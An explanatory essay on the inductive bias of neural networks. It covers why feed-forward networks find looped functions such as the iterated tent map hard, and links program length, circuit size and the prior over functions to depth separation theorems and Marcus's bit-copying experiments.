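# Simple functions that neural networks find hard: loops, parity, copying and the inductive bias of architectures

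## Short programs, feed-forward networks and inductive bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. In a feed-forward network, the input passes through a fixed number of layers and never returns to an earlier one. Such networks work well on tasks that nobody can write explicit rules for, such as recognising objects in photographs, but they can also fail on functions that a beginner could program in a minute. The usual explanation for these failures is that feed-forward networks have no loops.

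Consider a program of three lines:

```
def f(x):
    for i in range(1000000): x = step(x)
    return x
```

Here `step` stands for some fixed, simple operation on a string of bits. The program stores it once and runs it a million times. A feed-forward network that must produce f(x) in a single pass cannot run anything twice, so it needs either a million copies of `step`, stacked one above the other, or a shortcut that reaches the same result with less work. Some operations have shortcuts (if `step` adds 3, a million steps add 3,000,000), but for many others nobody knows one. Adding a zero to the number in the second line makes the program one character longer, but it makes the unrolled version, in which every repetition is written out, ten times as long.

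### What one pass computes

The simplest feed-forward network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which has layers of units that each hold one number. A unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer below, adds its own constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. This is usually ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, write the network as a recursion. The first layer computes h₁ = w₀x + b₀ from the input x, and each later one computes hₗ₊₁ = wₗσ(hₗ) + bₗ. Each layer has its own table of weights wₗ and list of constants bₗ, and σ is the ReLU. For a yes-or-no question, the output is 1 if the last number is positive and 0 otherwise.

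ReLU units can imitate logic gates. For two bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is AND. NOT is 1 − a. An MLP with enough layers can therefore perform any computation built from these gates. It needs about one unit per gate, plus some units that only pass values to later layers.

Training usually means gradient descent. It starts from random weights and measures the error on the examples as a single number, the loss. It then uses calculus to find how the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this over and over with small random batches of examples. In an MLP that held a thousand copies of `step`, an improvement to one copy would leave the other 999 unchanged. Weight sharing avoids this problem by using the same weights in several places. A convolutional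 network shares them across positions in an image. A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly, as recurrent networks do, so it can store `step` once.

The transformer, the architecture of language models, lies in between. It keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, and then a small MLP processes each position separately. The weights are the same at every position but normally differ from layer to layer, whereas a loop would reuse the same weights across layers. The number of layers does not grow with the length or difficulty of the input, so one pass is feed-forward with a fixed depth. A model that writes a chain of thought, intermediate text that it then reads back, runs its layers many times on one problem. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) likewise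 distinguishes networks of bounded depth, which cannot carry out every computation that a general-purpose computer can, from transformers with looped layers or a chain of thought, which can, given enough memory.

### Program length and circuit size

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, regardless of how long the program takes to run. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) explain in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* that switching from one universal language to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language matters little for complex functions. However, no general method can compute K.

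A function's circuit size is the number of elementary operations, such as AND, OR and NOT, in the smallest loop-free computation of that function. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a function on strings of every length needs a new circuit for each length. It also needs a new MLP for each length, whereas one program can handle all of them.

Both are cases of description length, the number of bits it takes to write a function down in a chosen language. Network weights can also serve as the language. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) defines a description length for feed-forward networks. It proves that if a short program in a certain simple language generated the data, then among the networks that fit the data, the one with the shortest description will, with high probability, make few errors on new data. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that network.

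A small circuit always yields a short program, because the circuit is itself a short description of the function's truth table (the list of its outputs on all inputs), as Allender notes in *The New Complexity Landscape around Circuit Minimization*. But a function with a short program can still need an enormous circuit. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all yes-or-no functions of n bits need circuits of the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions and far fewer small circuits. For 100 bits, that is about 10²⁸ gates. Take the first truth table of a 100-bit function, in numerical order, that no circuit of fewer than 10²⁷ gates computes. A program of perhaps a page can find this table with nested loops, testing every smaller circuit against each table in turn, and then look up the output for x. The program would not finish in the lifetime of the universe, but running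 time does not affect K.

Running time accounts for the difference. A program that stops quickly unrolls into a circuit of modest size, so a short program can require a huge circuit only if it runs for a long time. Allender describes a measure, KT, that adds the length of the program to the time needed to produce one entry of the truth table. Unlike program length alone, KT stays close to circuit size. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) likewise attributes the disadvantage of using circuits instead of programs to, roughly, the tasks where running time far exceeds description length.

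The split between program length and circuit size also appears in theorems about weights. For looped transformers with weights of fixed precision, Musat proved that the smallest total weight magnitude that suffices for f grows as K(f)/log K(f). Jacot proved a comparable theorem, with circuit size in place of program length, for residual networks, which are feed-forward networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The match is looser in Jacot's theorem because translating a circuit into a network and back may square the number of gates. Both theorems are about the best available weights, and researchers dispute whether trained networks favour short programs.

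### Inductive bias and P(f)

Training data almost never determine which function to learn. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) uses functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. If the learner sees the correct output for 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) still fit perfectly. A learner that picked among these at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well.

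One way to study an architecture's bias is to draw all the network's weights at random, typically from a bell curve, and see which function it computes before any training. The probability that it computes f is P(f), the prior over functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated P(f) by repeated sampling for a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If all functions were equally likely, each would have probability 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and the sample would almost certainly contain no repeats. Instead, some functions appeared many times, and the estimated probabilities span many orders of magnitude.

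If training picked at random among the weight settings that fit the data, the chance of ending at a function f that fits the data would be P(f) divided by the combined probability of all such functions. Mingard, Rees and their co-authors report that SGD follows this rule to a first approximation on many data sets. That leaves room for exceptions, and functions that networks find hard are an obvious place to look for them.

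### The simplicity-bias bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to networks a general result of Dingle and colleagues on maps from inputs to outputs, with weights as the inputs and functions as the outputs. In the notation of the 2019 paper by Mingard and colleagues the bound reads

P(f) ≲ 2^−(b·K̃(f) + a).

K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function.

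The argument for it is about codes. Fix an architecture and round the weights, so that the number of weight settings is finite. A short program can go through every setting, run the network on every input, and compile a table of all the functions with their probabilities. However long the table gets, the program only has to contain a description of the architecture, say c bits. Now lay the functions side by side on a line of length 1, each occupying a stretch of length P(f). To single out a function it is enough to name a point inside its stretch, and a long stretch needs few binary digits. In the standard code that Dingle and colleagues use, f costs about 1 − log₂ P(f) bits, so a function that one random setting in eight produces costs 4. The program and the code word together describe f completely. The shortest description of f cannot be longer than this one, so

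K(f) ≤ c + 1 − log₂ P(f), and hence P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c + 1).

A function that many weight settings produce has a short code and is therefore simple. A function whose complexity exceeds c by 100 bits has a probability of at most 2⁻⁹⁹.

This much has been proved, but the version used in practice, which replaces K with K̃ and uses fitted constants, is a conjecture. It has done well in tests on systems ranging from RNA folding to a model of financial trading. Dingle and colleagues require the map to be simple and nonlinear, to have many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and not to produce pseudorandom results.

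The last condition is needed because K̃ is only a stand-in for K. The network studies mostly use a measure derived from Lempel–Ziv compression as K̃. They write the outputs of f on all inputs as one string, 128 bits long for a seven-bit function, and count the distinct phrases that the compression algorithm needs. Repetitive strings score low. The digits of π score high even though a short program prints them, and the truth table of a long-running loop may well score high too. For such functions K is low but K̃ is high, so an experiment that plots P(f) against K̃ cannot show how the network treats short programs as such. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the general point that any actual predictor must correspond to some computable description length, and K is not computable.

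The coding argument does not show that networks have any bias, either. If all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits were equally probable, the proven inequality would still hold, because none of them has a complexity much above 128 bits. Mingard, Skalse and their co-authors proved the bias directly for the simplest network, a single unit without an added constant. The number of n-bit inputs on which a random unit outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The function that always outputs 0 therefore has probability 2⁻ⁿ, while the many functions that output 1 on exactly half of the inputs have a combined probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

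### Simple functions can be improbable

The bound is only an upper limit on P(f), so it makes complex functions improbable without making simple ones probable. On a universal computer fed with random bits, simple functions would be probable, because the bits spell out the shortest program for f with probability 2^−K(f), and P(f) is at least that high. Random weights in a network give no such lower limit. The shortest program may rely on a loop, and the network may need a great many precisely set weights to get the same result, or may be unable to get it at all. For example, a single unit cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, so P(f) is zero even though XOR takes one operation to program.

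In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) found simple but improbable outputs in all four maps they examined. One map turns economic time series into strings of 16 bits, with 1 for a value above the series' average and 0 for a value below it. A run of zeros followed by a run of ones is common, because any steadily rising series produces it. A row of ones with a single zero in the middle is equally simple but about a thousand times rarer, because it requires one very low value in a stretch of high ones. A complex output with high probability would require a simple map to create information out of nothing.

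The effect of the missing lower bound depends on how the outputs are chosen. Alaskandarani and Dingle guessed which of two outputs was more probable by picking the simpler one. For a finite-state transducer, a very limited kind of computer, the guess was right 79% of the time when random inputs had generated the two outputs, and 63% when the pair was drawn evenly from the list of all outputs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis explain the higher figure in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019). Outputs far below the bound have little probability even when added together, so random sampling seldom produces one. This explanation doesn't apply to a target function chosen because its program is short. Such a target wasn't drawn from a random network, so its probability may be far below the bound.

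Summaries of this work tend not to distinguish the general trend from what is true of a particular function. *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, an explanatory essay by one of the researchers involved, first notes correctly that simple functions can have a large P(f), and then concludes that P(f) is exponentially larger for simple functions than for complex ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) likewise gives simple targets a comparatively large share of the prior. These are fair descriptions of the general trend in the measurements, but they do not imply that a particular function with a short program has a large P(f).

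### Three questions to ask of a function

There are therefore three separate questions. Can the network express the function, and at what size? Are random weights likely to produce it? Does training find it, so that the network gives correct outputs on inputs outside the training set?

Universal approximation theorems answer part of the first question. In the classical form, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded region, but the number of units needed can be very large. For functions of n bits, Mingard, Skalse and their co-authors show that l hidden layers, each with n + 2^(n−1−log₂ l) + 1 units, are enough to express every function. For seven bits and two layers this is 40 units per layer, the size of the network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled. For 30 bits and two layers it is more than 268 million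 per layer. A construction that covers every function is in effect a lookup table, and it needs as many units for a function with a one-line program as for one whose outputs were chosen by coin tosses. It therefore doesn't show which functions a small network could express. Approximation on a bounded region also doesn't determine what the network does outside that region, or on strings longer than it was built for.

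Training can fail to find a function even when the network can express it. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their seven-bit network on various target functions. The network could express nearly every function of seven bits, but plain SGD often failed to fit even the training examples after many thousands of iterations. They switched to a variant that shows the network more of the examples it currently gets wrong, and this succeeded in almost all cases.

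## Repeating one step many times

The plainest kind of loop applies one function to its own output again and again. A standard example is the tent map, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 2x if x is at most 1/2, and 2 − 2x otherwise. Its graph has the shape of a tent, and two ReLU units compute it:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

Starting from 0.3, successive applications give 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Let t^T stand for T applications in a row.

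The graph of t has two straight pieces, one rising from 0 to 1 and one falling back to 0. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t(x) passes through every value from 0 to 1, so the graph of t(t(x)) has a complete tent over the left half of the interval. Over the right half, t(x) passes through the same values in reverse, which produces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so t^T has 2^T of them. For T = 20, the graph has 524,288 narrow tents made of 1,048,576 straight pieces, and a change of less than one millionth in x can move the output from 0 to 1.

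### Four ways to store the same function

A program for t²⁰ contains the formula for t and the number 20. A looped network stores about six numbers (two input weights, two added constants and two output weights) and runs the same layer 20 times. An unrolled network needs a separate copy of the layer for each step, so it has 20 hidden layers of two units each and stores about 120 numbers.

A network with only one hidden layer must be far larger. Its output is a weighted sum of ReLU units, and each unit can bend the graph at only one point. A graph with 1,048,576 straight pieces bends at 1,048,575 points, so the network needs at least that many units, with about three million weights.

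| Form | Size for T = 20 | Effect of one more step |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a loop | one formula and the number 20 | none |
| Looped network | about 6 numbers | none |
| Unrolled network, 20 hidden layers | about 120 numbers | about 6 more numbers |
| One hidden layer | at least 1,048,575 units | twice as many units |

Intermediate depths work as well. Since t⁵ has 32 pieces, one layer of 32 units can compute five steps at once, and four such layers compute t²⁰ with 128 units. Two layers of 1,024 units, each computing ten steps, also compute t²⁰, with over 99% fewer units than a single hidden layer needs.

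### What depth separation proves

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) showed that a shallow network that cannot match every tooth also cannot get nearly all of the answers right. The proof uses n = 2^k evenly spaced points x = i/2^k, each labeled 0 if i is even and 1 if i is odd. Applying the tent map k times gives exactly these labels.

The proof that shallow networks fail works by counting the straight pieces in a function's graph. If one function has a pieces and another has b, their sum has at most a + b, but feeding one into the other can produce a·b. A network with l layers of at most m ReLU units has at most (2m)^l pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the number of units per layer. A function with p pieces can cross the level 1/2 fewer than 2p times. Between crossings its predicted label stays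 the same while the true labels keep alternating, so it must be wrong on at least a fraction (n − 4p)/(3n) of the n points. For k = 20, a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units has at most 100,001 pieces and gets more than a fifth of the points wrong.

Results of this type are called depth separations. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the argument to every depth. For each k, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units can compute a function that no network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate to within an average error of 1/64. With k = 20, a network of 16,008 layers and 24,012 units computes a function that no network with at most 20 layers and a million units can approximate that closely. When the input is a single number, this deep network has only five distinct parameters, so its function is a small component repeated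 thousands of times. The theorem also covers convolutional networks built from ReLU and maximum units.

Each of these theorems shows a benefit of depth only for a particular family of functions, and Telgarsky counts this among the weaknesses of the 2015 result. Depth doesn't enable a small network to fit arbitrary data. The 2016 paper also proves that if the labels are random and the points sufficiently outnumber the parameters, a network of any fixed shape will almost certainly misclassify at least a quarter of the points.

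The difficulty also depends on how the network receives x. In the classification problem above, the label is the last binary digit of i, so a network that receives i as 20 separate bits can copy that bit to its output. More generally, T applications of the tent map delete the first T binary digits of x and, if the last deleted digit is a 1, flip all the remaining ones. So the tent map has a shortcut, just as adding 3 a million times does, and the depth is needed to extract a distant digit from a single number. Many other loops also shrink to far fewer layers when a network combines their steps in parallel. To show that a loop needs its full length, one has to prove that no shortcut exists.

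Depth separation compares the best possible weights of each network and does not show whether training finds them. Training may not find them for t²⁰, because a thousand random examples are spread over 524,288 teeth. Nearly every example is alone on its tooth, so the outputs look like random numbers. A learner that does not already favor repeated tents has no basis for inferring the function from these examples.

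The function's steepness is another obstacle. Telgarsky notes that t^k has slopes of 2^k, and that a standard analysis based on slopes can erase the benefit of depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) makes this precise for a similar iterated sawtooth. It measures a network by a norm that reflects the size of its weights rather than by its number of units, and shows that the norm needed for the sawtooth grows exponentially with the number of steps at any depth. The deep network still has few units, but a bias toward functions of low norm in this sense gives a learner no preference for it.

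### The price in training data

A network that stores a step many times may also need more examples. Ruffini (2016), in *Models, Networks and Algorithmic Complexity*, linked the length of a network's description to the amount of training data it needs.

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-Learning Gains of Turing Machines over Circuits and Neural Networks*, worked out this link for idealised learners that pick the shortest description, in some language, that agrees with every training example. The choice of language alone determines such a learner's inductive bias. They compare programs for a Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of a general-purpose computer) with circuits listed gate by gate. Their results for circuits also hold for plain neural networks with finite-precision numbers and no shared weights, because translating between the two changes the description length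 by at most a constant factor.

The sample bound follows from a short calculation. Suppose the shortest description of the target function has D bits. There are fewer than 2^(D+1) descriptions of that length or less, and the learner never picks a longer one. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore below 2^(D+1)·(1 − ε)^m, and this drops below δ once

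m ≥ (1/ε)·[(D + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)].

The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the description length. Learning a 200-bit program with an error of at most 1%, with 99% confidence, takes no more than about 14,400 examples. If a network stores the same content in 20 separate copies, its description has 4,000 bits and the bound rises to about 278,000. Pinon and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor for some learning problems, so the difference isn't just the result of a loose proof.

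If programs may run for any length of time, their advantage over circuits can be exponential. For inputs of n bits, some functions take at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n times as many examples to learn with circuits as with programs. The proof uses a function similar to the page-long program that searches for a truth table without a small circuit, and it is just as impractical to compute.

The more relevant case is a program whose running time is at most some fixed power n^c. Such a program unrolls into a circuit of roughly n^c log n gates, so the gain that the sample bound can establish is at most about n^c log² n. Pinon and colleagues prove a gain that is at least nearly linear, growing at least as fast as n^(1−γ) for every γ above 0. Description length has a gap of this size because a function that depends on all n bits needs at least n − 1 gates, while its program can stay the same length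 for every n. They also prove a matching gap in the number of examples. Circuits have at most a constant-factor advantage over programs by the same bound, because a program can always contain a circuit and a few fixed instructions for evaluating it.

### Whether the gain can exceed linear

The gap between n and n^c is wide, and Pinon and colleagues connect it to famous open problems. Let P be the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Using the sample bound to prove a gain above n^(1+γ), for some fixed γ > 0, would also prove that some problem in P needs circuits larger than linear size. If the gain never exceeds roughly n, then P differs from NP.

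If some problem in E, the class of problems solvable in time 2^O(n), needs circuits of exponential size, then the gain can exceed any fixed power of n, given a large enough polynomial limit on the running time. Research on removing randomness from algorithms uses the same assumption.

Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, states that nobody has yet proved a superlinear circuit lower bound for any function in NP. So far, only the constant in front of n has improved. According to Li and Zhong (2026), in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, the best bound for an explicit function was about 3.1n gates in 2022 and has since risen to about 3.5n. *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) cites a bound of about 4n. All of these bounds are linear, although almost every function of n bits needs exponentially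 many gates.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential and far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and Frei (2026) argue that a weaker hypothesis about satisfiability remains plausible.

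The refutation also produced a superlinear lower bound on circuit size, because a fast enough counting algorithm can be turned into a lower bound. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, report OpenAI's result that some problem needs on the order of m√(log m) gates for infinitely many input lengths m. At a million input bits, the factor √(log m) is about 4.5. However, the problem belongs to the class solvable by exponential-time programs with access to an oracle for NP, which is far larger than NP.

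Ren and Williams (2026), in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, come closer to proving the assumption about E. They prove a bound of 2ⁿ/n gates, nearly the maximum, for exponential-time programs that may consult a certain randomised oracle and receive one bit of advice. The conditional theorem needs an exponential bound for E itself, without the oracle or the advice. So far, only a nearly linear gain has been proved, and any larger gain is still a conjecture.

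### How a description charges for repetition

The comparison so far has charged a network for every copy of a repeated part. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* uses a different accounting and reaches a much more favourable result for feed-forward networks. It defines a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, simple if-statements and for loops. One of its examples tests whether a number n is prime by trying all products. In essence:

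```
count = 0
for i in 2..n:
    for j in 2..n:
        if i*j == n: count = count + 1
return (count == 0)
```

For any program in this language and any limit N, there is a feed-forward ReLU network that gives the same output as the program on all inputs up to N. Such a network can be enormous. To follow the program above for every n up to 1,000, it must have room for 998,001 passes through the inner line.

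The network's description still stays short, because the coding scheme writes a repeated string of bits once, followed by the number of repetitions. A program with L statements and V variables, whose values never exceed B, yields a network that can be described in at most on the order of L³V² ln B bits. Raising N from a thousand to a million multiplies the number of passes by about a million but only doubles the logarithm.

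By the same sample bound as before, the shortest network that fits n random examples of numbers up to N, labelled prime or not prime, has an expected error of the order of (ln N)/n. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so always answering "not prime" gives an error of about 1/ln N. The network does clearly better than this once n is well above (ln N)², which is about 190 for N = 1,000,000. However, the hidden constant is large, since L³V² is 16,807 for a program with seven statements and seven variables. The theorem shows how slowly the need for data grows with N, but gives little guidance about how many examples are actually needed.

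Both theories concern feed-forward networks, which contain no loops, and both use a learner that picks the shortest description. They differ in how many bits a repeated step adds to that description. If each number in the unrolled tent-map network takes 10 bits, a gate-by-gate list of 20 steps takes 1,200 bits. A list with repetition counts takes 60 bits for one step, five for the number 20, and a few more for punctuation. Writing "this block, 20 times" is a for loop, so the second scheme moves the loop from the network into the language that describes it.

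A learner that treats every copy as a separate choice therefore needs more data, but the missing loop alone does not force this. Ruffini's definitions include both ways of counting. They measure a network by the length of the shortest program that specifies it, to which identical layers would add little, but then relate this length to the number of parameters, to which identical layers add much more. Repetition counts shorten the description of exact repeats, but not of weights that look irregular yet come from a short program, such as the digits of π.

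### What gradient descent charges

Neither theory describes how networks are trained in practice. Pinon and colleagues deliberately ignore the computation needed to find the shortest description, and the theorem about for loops assumes that the learner already has it. Trying all short descriptions takes time exponential in their length, and gradient descent does not search this way.

Training a network without loops corrects every copy of a repeated step separately, so its treatment of repetition looks more like the gate-by-gate list. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks the weights by penalising the sum of their squares, also counts each copy separately. Twenty identical copies of a step incur twenty times the penalty of one, while a looped network incurs the penalty only once because it reuses the same weights.

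Looping also affects how likely a randomly initialized network is to compute the function. Suppose, as a crude model, that each weight has to fall into the right tenth of its range for the network to compute t²⁰. A looped network with six weights then computes it with probability 10⁻⁶, and the unrolled network with 120 weights does so with probability 10⁻¹²⁰. Other weight settings of the unrolled network may compute the same function, but they would have to raise the probability by a factor of 10¹¹⁴ to close the gap. Under this model, the prior P(f) differs vastly between the two architectures, even though the function has the same short program in both cases.

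*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) builds a proof on this difference. Its architecture shares one small set of weights across all positions and layers, so the number of free weights stays constant as the network grows. Any short, efficient learning algorithm corresponds to some setting of these weights, and a random draw finds that setting with a probability that does not shrink as the problem grows. Repeating the draw and checking the results on held-out data eventually finds a setting that works at least as well. For an unrolled circuit of the same algorithm, the probability would be exponentially small in the size of the data set. Goel and colleagues concede that the constants are far too large for practical use. The proof also relies on random search over the shared weights, so it does not show that gradient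 descent would find the algorithm.

### Weight size in looped networks

Weight decay favours functions that a network can compute with small weights. For looped transformers, Musat's theorem relates the smallest sufficient norm to program length: the norm scales as K(f)/log K(f), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. However, the theorem requires strong conditions on the loop.

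The network in the theorem applies a single transformer block repeatedly until a special unit signals that the computation is finished. The context grows by one position after every pass, which gives the network unlimited memory. The weights are multiples of a fixed step size δ, up to a fixed maximum, while the intermediate values are exact fractions. The norm counts the block's weights once, regardless of the number of passes.

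Under these conditions, the proof converts networks into programs and back. Each nonzero weight adds at least a fixed amount to the norm, so a network with a small norm has few of them. A program can describe the network by listing these weights and their positions. The number of bits per position grows with the logarithm of the number of nonzero weights. In the other direction, Musat shows how to store a program in the pattern of which weights are zero, using almost all the bits that the positions can hold. For very large K, the two directions agree. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need roughly 50,000 weights of the smallest nonzero size.

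Running time does not affect K, so a program that repeats a step a million times needs only slightly more weights than one that repeats it 20 times. Jacot's theorem for residual networks uses circuit size instead of program length, so in those networks the same preference for small weights can favour small circuits.

The theorem covers only the weights that fit the data with the smallest possible norm. Musat also considered drawing weights at random from a bell curve and keeping those that fit the data. Based on preliminary work, he thinks the resulting distribution over functions is unlikely to come close to one that weights each function by the length of its shortest program, even when the network has a loop.

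## Copying a bit string and recognising palindromes

Iterating the tent map is hard because each step depends on the result of the one before. A one-line loop can also copy a string of bits (`for i in range(n): out[i] = x[i]`), but none of its steps depends on any other, so the unrolled loop is a single layer of n parallel wires. Networks can still fail to learn to copy, and psychologists and computer scientists have argued for decades about what this failure means.

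### Copying odd numbers after seeing only even ones

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, posed the task as part of an argument about whether neural networks could replace rules and variables in theories of the mind. The learner sees only even numbers from 0 to 31, written with five binary digits and each paired with itself, so the input 01110 has the output 01110. It must then give an output for 11111. The adults Marcus asked informally all answered 11111. But even numbers end in 0, so no training example shows what to do with a 1 in the last place.

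Marcus used ten-digit binary strings and a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs. When the training set contained all 1,024 strings, the network learned to copy them all. When it contained only the even numbers, the network failed on the odd ones, returning 0 as the last digit. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of layers or the order of the examples made no difference.

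A smaller case shows why. Take three digits and a single layer, with no hidden units and no added constants:

y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃
y₂ = w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + w₂₃x₃
y₃ = w₃₁x₁ + w₃₂x₂ + w₃₃x₃

The layer copies its input if w₁₁, w₂₂ and w₃₃ are 1 and all other weights are 0. Gradient descent on the squared error changes wᵢⱼ in proportion to (tᵢ − yᵢ)·xⱼ, where tᵢ is the correct output. Every even number has x₃ = 0, so the three weights in the last column never move. The other six do learn. The first two outputs come to follow their own inputs, and the third, whose correct value is always 0, comes to ignore the first two inputs. Training ends with this table of weights:

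```
1  0  a
0  1  b
0  0  c
```

Here a, b and c are the weights' random initial values. If they are small, the layer turns 111 into roughly 110. Weight decay shrinks them to zero, which makes the output exactly 110.

The two 1s on the diagonal are copies of one instruction, and c should be a third. The network learns each copy separately, so learning the first two doesn't help it learn c. Marcus calls this training independence. Training never changes the weights leaving an input that is always 0, and it adjusts the weights into each output using only that output's error. Hidden layers don't remove the problem, because each output still has to learn from its own examples how to use the hidden units.

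Training a network on the last digit in an earlier task doesn't help either. Marcus first trained a network to copy all the strings, odd ones included, and then trained it to reverse strings using only even numbers, but it did not reverse the odd ones. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) describes a similar result for a network with a switch that sets whether it copies or inverts four digits. The network was trained to invert all 16 strings but to copy only those ending in 0, and it could not copy 1111.

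### Networks and encodings that pass the test

Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, tried five ways of learning the five-digit version.

| Method | Error on even numbers (training) | Error on odd numbers (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear layer | 0.000008 | 0.99 |
| Convolutional layer | 0.00017 | 0.00003 |
| 0 and 1 exchanged | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |
| Orthogonal weights | 0.00013 | 0.00004 |
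| One number instead of five digits | 0.000005 | 0.000008 |

A layer that gets four digits right and returns 0 instead of 1 for the fifth has a squared error, summed over the digits, of 1. The plain layer's error of 0.99 is therefore about what the argument above predicts.

The convolutional layer succeeds because it uses the same weights at every position. In the three-digit case, each output is u times the digit to the left, plus v times the digit in the same place, plus s times the digit to the right. The first two positions are enough to determine that v = 1 and u = s = 0. The third position uses the same weights, so the layer copies a 1 there even though the training data had none in that position.

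The next two methods are closer to tricks. The first exchanges the symbols, so that the digit 0 enters the network as 1 and the digit 1 as 0. The last input and the last output are then always 1 during training. In a layer without added constants, the last input is the only reliable source of that output, so the layer learns to connect the two. If two digits never changed in training, training would not determine which of the two inputs each output should use. An added constant would also defeat the method by supplying the 1 itself. Marcus indeed reports that ordinary networks trained with an input fixed at a value other than 0 simply return that value every time.

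Mitchell and colleagues make the weights orthogonal, which forces the columns of the weight table to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another. Once the first two columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the last can only be (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, −1), and taking absolute values at the output removes the minus sign. This method also depends on there being only one unseen digit, because with two, the last two columns could still rotate freely.

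The final method turns the five digits into a single number and learns that the output equals the input. It extends to numbers of any size and to other linear functions. Mitchell and colleagues consider it probably the only practical solution of the five, but they also call it cheating, since a single number has no separate last digit to generalise to.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the main comparison with 100 random starting points. Both layers fitted the 16 even numbers perfectly. On the odd numbers, the plain layer got 12% right and the convolutional layer 100%. The 12% presumably comes from untrained weights that happened to start at suitable values. The plain layer can compute every function the convolutional layer can, so it did not fail for lack of expressive power.

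### Is the rule too large, or are the data too few?

Copying has a compact form even in a network without loops, so the lack of one cannot explain why copying is hard. A plain layer copies n digits with n nonzero weights, and a circuit needs only wires, not gates. Marcus likewise says that a network wired to copy has essentially the same diagram as the copying circuit in a computer chip.

A better explanation is that the training data don't determine the answer. Each of the 16 odd numbers could map to any of 32 outputs, so 32¹⁶ = 2⁸⁰ functions fit all the even examples. Adding one odd number to the training set tests this explanation. In the three-digit layer, the example 001 → 001 forces a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, as would any other odd number. The layer now learns the rule, even though the rule is no more compact than before.

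A linear layer without bias terms can learn to copy all strings of n bits from n training strings, provided that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Ten such strings are therefore enough for all 1,024 of Marcus's cases. Training can fail even if every bit takes both values. If two bits are always equal in training, a layer whose weights start at zero gives each of them half the weight, so it outputs one half for both when they differ. When the bits vary independently, copying is among the easiest functions for a network to learn.

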